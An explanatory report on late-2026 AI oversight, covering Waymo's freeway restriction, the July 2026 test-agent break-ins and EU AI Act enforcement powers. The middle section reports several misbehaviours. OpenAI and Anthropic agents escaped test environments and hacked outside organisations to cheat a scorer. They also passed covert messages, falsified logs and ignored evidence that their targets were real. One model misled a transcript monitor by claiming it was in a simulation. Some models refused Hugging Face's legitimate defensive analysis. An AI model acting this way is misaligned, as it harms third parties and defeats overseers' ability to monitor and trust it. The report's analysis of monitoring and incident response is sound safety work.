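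A description of new software should not be enough this time, because Waymo had one in June and the cars still failed. Test results would be better evidence. If a car has probability q of wrongly entering a closure, the chance that it gets all n closures right is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n. So to be 95% confident that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the DMV would need to see them handle about 3,000 without an error. The test closures would have to be as varied as real ones, and a major software update would weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

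Waymo can collect some of this evidence while the order is in force, because it is still allowed to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It should count each time a specialist has to take over to keep the car out of a closed lane.

On 19 November Waymo filed its recalls over closed lanes and hand signals. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy for closed lanes. The open recall gives the DMV a separate ground for keeping the cars off freeways, even if Waymo disputed that the cars were an imminent hazard.

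### The figure of 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo's best argument against the order is its overall record. Fortune reported in November that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, people in general are much safer around a Waymo than around a human-driven car.

But that figure barely reflects the hazard the DMV identified. The analysis ended before the autumn incidents, and most of the miles were probably on city streets, since public freeway service was only a few months old. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so even an analysis that covered the autumn would not have counted them as injury crashes.

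A serious local danger can also disappear in a good average. Suppose human drivers have an injury crash rate of 1 everywhere, in whatever unit, and Waymo's overall rate is 0.18. Suppose also that 0.1% of Waymo's miles are near freeway closures and that its cars are 20 times as dangerous as human drivers there. If x is Waymo's rate on all its other miles, then

0.999x + 0.001 × 20 = 0.18,

so x is about 0.16. Waymo would have 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers away from closures and 82% fewer overall. Nobody could tell from the second number that its cars were extremely dangerous to road crews.

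The cars also share their software, so they tend to make the same mistake. On 18 May, for example, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver isn't much more likely to do the same. A company's total crashes can also rise while its crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, although Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

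The legal test requires that a severe injury be substantially likely, and none of this proves that it was. The 11 autumn incidents caused no injuries, but that is compatible with a risk of injury of up to about 24% per incident, by the same kind of calculation as for the closures. The overall risk also depends on how often incidents happen. The 11 happened within 40 days, and in the spring Waymo took 41 days from its pause to finish updating the fleet. If another investigation took that long and the cars stayed on the freeways, one might expect about 11 more incidents.

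| Chance of a severe injury per incident | Chance of at least one in 11 incidents |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 43% |

This assumes that the incidents are independent, and some of the 11 may have happened outside California. Nobody knows the true risk per incident, but it could easily be a few per cent when cars travel fast near people on foot. The DMV's finding therefore seems reasonable, though not certain.

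### What the restriction costs

A lawful override can make people less safe overall. Waymo's trips take longer without freeways, which Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes could affect how it compares with Uber and Lyft. Some passengers will switch to human drivers, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures. Others will stay with Waymo but travel on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians than freeways.

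Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, an invented figure, and Waymo's cars have 82% fewer. Each million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars then adds 0.82 injury crashes. If the restriction prevents 11 incursions, each with a 2% chance of an injury, it prevents 0.22 injuries. It therefore causes more injuries than it prevents once it shifts more than about 270,000 miles to human drivers. If one injury in a construction zone counts as ten ordinary ones, because being hit by a car at freeway speed is often fatal, the break-even point rises to about 2.7 million miles.

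Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so a long restriction could plausibly move that many miles to human drivers. However, the 82% figure may not hold on freeways, and most passengers may stay with Waymo. It may also be unfair to put road workers in danger for a small gain to passengers, because the workers, unlike the passengers, did not choose to be near a driverless car.

The restriction does little harm in its first few weeks and leaves time for an investigation, but with each extra month more people switch to other drivers. The DMV could reduce this shift by replacing the ban with narrower limits, such as allowing freeway rides only at hours with few planned closures. These limits would not have prevented the incident on Interstate 280, because officers can slow traffic at any time, so Waymo would still have to show that its cars respond properly to police.

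## The agent break-ins of July 2026: who noticed and how long it took

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that its AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of at least three organisations, two of which had not noticed when Anthropic contacted them.

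Developers run these tests to find out how well a model can hack, so they switch off the safeguards that normally stop it from trying. They rely on the test environment to keep the agents from reaching anything outside it.

### The alarms at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

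| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Suspicious network activity during a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring | Trouble with an internal service that agents had taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
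| About 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | An intruder in its systems | Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual account activity in its research systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

OpenAI's best chances to prevent the break-in came on 27 June and 5 July. On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and get further into the network, but the test continued. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been exchanging messages, or why it mattered. OpenAI closed the security hole and restarted the tests, and within a day agents had reached the internet again by another route.

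If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have lost little more than time and computing power. By the threshold formula from the first section, even a small risk of a break-in would have justified stopping it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### How long the attack lasted

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Its technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or about four and a half days. For roughly the first two days, the agents were preparing outside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI dates the first leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, which fits Hugging Face's statement that the agents were inside for about two and a half days.

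The agents took 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, their busiest day, or 44% of the total, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

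Hugging Face's cut-off was only one reason the attack ended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators could not find out why. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack on the Monday.

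A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped it detect the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from the logs in hours instead of days. But the first models Hugging Face tried for this analysis, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

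### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI's monitoring never raised an alarm about the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the first leak from Hugging Face and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that was not part of the earlier break-in. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

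On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had found it by 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing evidence. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

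### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to cheat on their test. According to its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, they had inferred that the platform might hold the solutions. OpenAI also describes the agents as searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but think they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their view, the agents could already produce the answers but thought the scorer might reject any they had not reached legitimately.

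Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about the agents' motive, because they read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have prevented the attack. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got an answer.

A second difference matters more for detection, because an agent that can falsify the records a monitor uses could hide a later attack. OpenAI states that none of the agents' attempts it observed to falsify records of their actions affected the logs its monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small trials. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use different records from those transcripts, or if OpenAI overlooked the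 false entries.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic saw signs that models had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it tried to notify the three affected organisations but could reach only two. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

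The search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six runs, four of them against the same organisation. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months before finding it after two days of searching.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The first search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

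All four break-ins happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. Anthropic believed these environments had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic has not explained exactly what each side assumed. Neither company checked every route to the internet before the tests or noticed the problem in the logs, so each was in effect relying on the other's safeguards. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk in their hiring example.

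Anthropic made matters worse by falsely telling each model that it had no internet access and by not saying which systems it could attack. A model could therefore mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Anthropic now tells outside testers to give an order ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access"), because an order still applies if someone has left a connection open.

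Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It withdrew that view in September because further experiments suggested that the models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised the same thing, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from various points. The model in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Developers can at least give models a way to abort, though they can't rely on models to stop themselves.

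### Why nobody was watching the tests

Both companies watched their models less closely in tests than in some other uses. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but mainly used them on its staff's use of coding agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

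Random sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of the 141,006 runs and recognised every break-in it saw, it would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of seeing at least one of the six runs with break-ins. Its chance of finding all three incidents would have been about 0.3% ((1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1).

Safeguards that block hacking would have spoiled the measurement, so there was good reason to switch them off. That reason does not apply to a monitor that silently alerts a person. Such a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to flag at OpenAI, where the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning and recognized the attack as outside their task.

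### What the independent investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. At OpenAI's invitation, they spent six days at the company. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

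The report reached no verdict on OpenAI's monitoring, so it does not confirm that the monitoring has improved. It was written under an agreement with OpenAI that excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned corrections. The agreement also covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May and the alert of 19 July.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of such incidents need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which the company had locked away, and their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

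They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying but could not rule this out.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

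METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information. METR's report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

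### Which changes the companies have made

OpenAI's report of 26 August lists many corrections under the heading "Changes made", but some were still plans. Anthropic reported on its own progress five days later.

| | In place by late August | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shutdown of the main model; stronger isolation for high-risk code; wider monitoring of agents' reasoning; alerts to staff at any hour | A tool to halt tests across the company; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert; clearer rules on who can order a stop |
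| Anthropic | A live monitor that blocks attempts to escape and ends the task; stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests; rules for outside testers | Review of some paused training environments; repairs to faulty test environments; controls to stop staff from running agents with weaker protection by accident |

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, before the change, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

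OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it reached that conclusion. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and people at OpenAI had already received two alerts but had not kept the tests stopped.

The 20 September incident, described in the section on GPT-6.1 Astra, was a better test of the new arrangements. The model still found a gap in the network, but the quick alert and the long pause that followed show that detection and response had improved since July.

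When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But one type of monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that also checked the network connection would be harder to mislead, because it would not depend on what the model wrote.

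### Relying on companies to speak up

In July, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all voluntarily published accounts within two weeks. Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's announcement. Without that announcement, the April incident might still be unknown, since neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed it.

Anthropic had evidence of the break-ins in its own files for months and did not look for it until a competitor had an accident. This is the best reason not to depend on developers to search their own records. Outsiders cannot tell a developer that has never searched its test records from one that has searched and found nothing.

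OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, because by 20 July Hugging Face knew who was responsible and had already told the public and law enforcement about the attack. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of good faith, because Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they had not detected. But the whole industry was under scrutiny at the time, and Anthropic might have been slower to publish otherwise.

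A company that discloses voluntarily also decides how much to reveal. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI added only seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a detailed report. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's full account in August still left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled the gap. They found that OpenAI had told the agents to use one specified method and that any other would fail, so the agents had not simply misunderstood the task.

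A legal duty to report incidents, which the next two sections discuss, would make it riskier for a company to keep quiet about an incident but would not make it search for incidents. If the reporting period started when a developer became aware of an incident, as it does under Article 73 of the AI Act, Anthropic's period for an incident in April would not have started until late July.

Regulators could therefore require developers to search their test records regularly. This seems practical because, in Anthropic's larger scan, a simple first pass removed 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any. It is harder to know whether a search has found everything. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and although the second found all four, the company already knew what those looked like. An outside assessor could add simulated break-ins to the records without telling the developer where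 they were, then count how many the search found.

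## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers of general-purpose AI models hand over documents, open their models to testing, change or withdraw a model, and pay fines. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to demand information, but it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins.

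### What the Commission enforces and how a case starts

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, developers must document any such model they put on the EU market, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

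Only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed national authorities' enforcement of the GDPR. Developers also cannot argue that another country's authority should have had the case, the objection that defeated Italy's fine against OpenAI.

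The AI Office can start an investigation on its own initiative or at a national authority's request, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. A company that builds on a model can complain about the model's developer. If a panel of 60 independent experts has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can also alert the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. A majority of the panel must support an alert, and the AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

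### From a conversation to a recall

| Step | When the Commission can take it | Evidence it needs | The developer's main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | At any time | None | To decline |
| Information request (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | No suspicion of a breach | To know the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Reasons for requesting access | To know those reasons, and to comment on outside experts |
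| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | For risk mitigation, a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | To respond first unless the matter is urgent, and to offer commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | After a breach, or a failure to comply with one of the powers above | Proof of a breach, and of intent or negligence | To see the file, reply to preliminary findings and go to court |

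The AI Office describes dialogue as "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office had held such talks for a year before it gained its other powers, and it planned to continue the talks afterwards. Dialogue is the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but developers can decline to take part.

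Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must supply the information the Commission requests, and it remains responsible if its lawyers send an incomplete or misleading answer. The power is broad because the Commission doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing to use it. Its weakness is that the Commission has to know what to ask for, a problem California's DMV had with Cruise's crash video.

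An evaluation lets the Commission test the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate compliance only if the information it gathered earlier was insufficient, so inadequate answers from a developer make an evaluation easier to justify. The Commission can test for systemic risks without meeting this condition.

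Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to request risk mitigation, but the article sets no such test for a recall, even though a recall is far more drastic. A court would probably demand at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A recall may be impossible if the developer has published the model for download, since nobody can collect every copy.

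A developer of a systemic-risk model can avoid an imposed measure by offering commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way without a finding that they broke the law. Settling is faster than proving a breach, but other developers learn little from it about what the law requires.

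Before the Commission orders a measure, the developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond. This right comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product safety authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the law also applies to general-purpose models. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

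### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it on a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks a relevant rule of the AI Act
- fails to answer an information request, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
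- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for refusing information or access. Christoph gives it as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets a single maximum for all four grounds for fines. The lower figures may come from Article 99(5). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that this article sets them for companies that give authorities wrong information about AI systems rather than models.

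For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, whereas a 1% ceiling would be €400 million. (The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.) Suppose the developer's internal documents would prove a breach for which it expects a fine of €900 million. If the ceiling for refusing information were 1% and the Commission had no other way to prove the breach, the developer could save at least €500 million by withholding the documents. Under the single ceiling, the fine for refusing could be higher than the fine for the breach.

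Few fines reach the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer has made. Suppose the same company would gain €300 million by skipping a risk assessment and launching a model early. By the deterrence formula from the first section, a €1.2 billion fine would deter it if the chance of being fined were above 25%. A €200 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain.

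Losing access to the EU market may therefore be the stronger threat. If a quarter of the company's turnover comes from the EU and depends on one model, that model brings in about €27 million a day there. A withdrawal lasting just over six weeks would cost the company €1.2 billion in revenue.

A developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

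### The procedural rules of July 2026

The AI Act left the details of evaluations and fining procedures to the European Commission, which set them out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August.

For an evaluation, the Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the computers that host it. It can also demand the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. This is much more access than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, where they could not run the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

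The Commission has less power to question people. Mondaq describes a power to inspect a company's premises and interview anyone under investigation, but that power applies to AI systems, and Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent for models. METR considers staff interviews necessary for investigating incidents like the break-ins. The Commission can send written questions instead, but lawyers will probably draft the answers.

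The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A developer that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them well, which would ruin the test for later models. But logs also help a company notice intruders, so switching them off would make it easier to steal a model undetected.

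In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation. The order is therefore less purely an override than the DMV's power over driverless cars, which requires a hazard but no sign that anyone broke a rule. If a model proved dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

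Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then ask to see the file, and it gets the documents cited in the findings with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally see unredacted versions of all the documents on the file except internal ones, but they may not share the contents with the developer. This protects other companies' secrets, but it also means that the developer's own engineers, who may be best able to spot a mistake in the evidence, can't check all of it.

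If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case. The Commission can reopen the case if, for example, the developer breaks its commitments, the closing decision was based on misleading information, or the risks from the model change significantly.

The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Any step in its investigation, such as an information request, restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten years. For conduct that ended on 13 July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face stopped, the original deadline would be July 2031. A request sent on 6 November 2026 would move it to November 2031, and later steps could extend it to July 2036. Court proceedings could add more time.

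### What the industry asked for

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to much of the draft regulation in April.

| CCIA Europe's request | The final regulation |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, not 14 days | At least 21 days |
| A right to object to outside experts | Developers can send reasoned observations, and the Commission may drop an expert who clearly fails the criteria |
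| Consultation on how to share real-time data | The Commission may invite developers to propose other methods |
| Narrow grounds for reopening a closed case | Some listed grounds, but others remain possible |
| More than 50 pages for complex cases | No waiver, though annexes of evidence don't count |
| API access as the preferred method, and no employee-level access | No preference for an API, and employee-level access stays |
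| No power to switch off logging | The power stays |
| No restarting of the limitation period | It still restarts |
| No interim measures | They stay |

The Commission at least partly met some procedural requests but kept its main powers. The three-week deadline is a reasonable compromise. It is short for a dispute about how a model behaves, but the developer will usually have been answering questions for months by then.

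CCIA Europe's objection to interim measures is the most likely to matter in court. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add a power missing from the law it implements. The regulation is based on two articles of the Act, one that lets the Commission set out how evaluations work and another that lets it set out procedures and safeguards for fines. An order that keeps a model off the market is hard to fit under either. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order would only let it act sooner.

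CCIA Europe also complained that developers would have no right to be heard before an interim order. That complaint is weaker because Article 94 of the AI Act already gives them 10 working days to respond, or a prompt review afterwards if the case is too urgent to wait.

A developer that received an interim order would almost certainly challenge its legal basis, and the Commission could lose on that point however dangerous the model was. The Garante's fine against OpenAI failed on a similar question of competence. In an emergency, it would be safer for the Commission to request a restriction under Article 93 and rely on the exception for urgency, which the Act itself provides.

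### Reporting deadlines under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. According to Christoph, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta has not signed.

| Serious incident | First report after the developer becomes aware |
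|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Apart from the five-day deadline for cybersecurity, the reporting deadlines are close to those in Article 73 for high-risk systems.

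If the July break-ins count as serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline fell around 25 July and Anthropic's around 29 July. On 31 July a Commission official said both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it reported in time. Anthropic went public on 30 July, about a day after its deadline, so the official's statement doesn't show whether it reported in time.

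The deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that the AI Office received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

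### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first formal information requests within four weeks of gaining the power. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but at least some must have gone out earlier.)

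According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of questions. One, for developers of advanced models, covered safety, security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. For those companies, the Commission moved to a binding request after dialogue had failed, as an enforcement pyramid requires.

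The Commission did not at first name the companies it had questioned. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). These early questions were mostly about the companies' general precautions. Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe.

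That was more than three months after both companies had told the Commission about the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources date the questions to October, which would shorten the delay by a few weeks at most. The Commission could not compel answers before 2 August, and it had been talking to both companies in the meantime. But it could have included a question as short as "how many incidents have you had?" in its August requests.

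On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

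The timing of the break-ins may also be a problem, because they all happened before the Commission's powers took effect in August. The agents left Hugging Face on 13 July, and Anthropic's incidents were earlier. The Commission could argue that the duties already applied and that only their enforcement began in August. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that nobody should face a fine that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on events after 2 August, such as the incident of 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access.

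### Whether the law covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic can also argue that the AI Act did not apply to their tests. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. More importantly, its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) notes that the developer must comply once it puts the model on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the break-ins.

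According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face.

This reply makes practical sense. Research is exempt because a model in a laboratory can't hurt the public, and that reason no longer applies when the model breaks into another company's servers. Hardwareluxx also points out that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent attacking a real company is in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended.

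The wording of the law is less helpful to the Commission. Putting a model on the market means supplying it to others as part of a business, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The exception for real-world tests was presumably written for companies that choose to test a product on the public. Under the Commission's reading, a developer also could not know whether the law applied to a test until the test had gone wrong.

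The Commission has a better argument, which does not depend on the escape. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that sells one advanced model and tests the next with its safeguards off may create this kind of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic could still object that the duty applies to each model separately, and only once that model is on the market.

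Whether the exclusion applies may therefore depend largely on which models took part. It covers only research done before a model goes on the market, so it does not protect a model that the company was already selling in the EU on the day of the test. Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into one organisation's systems, is a commercial model, and the Commission can ask Anthropic for the date of the test. The Commission's case is weaker for Anthropic's internal research model.

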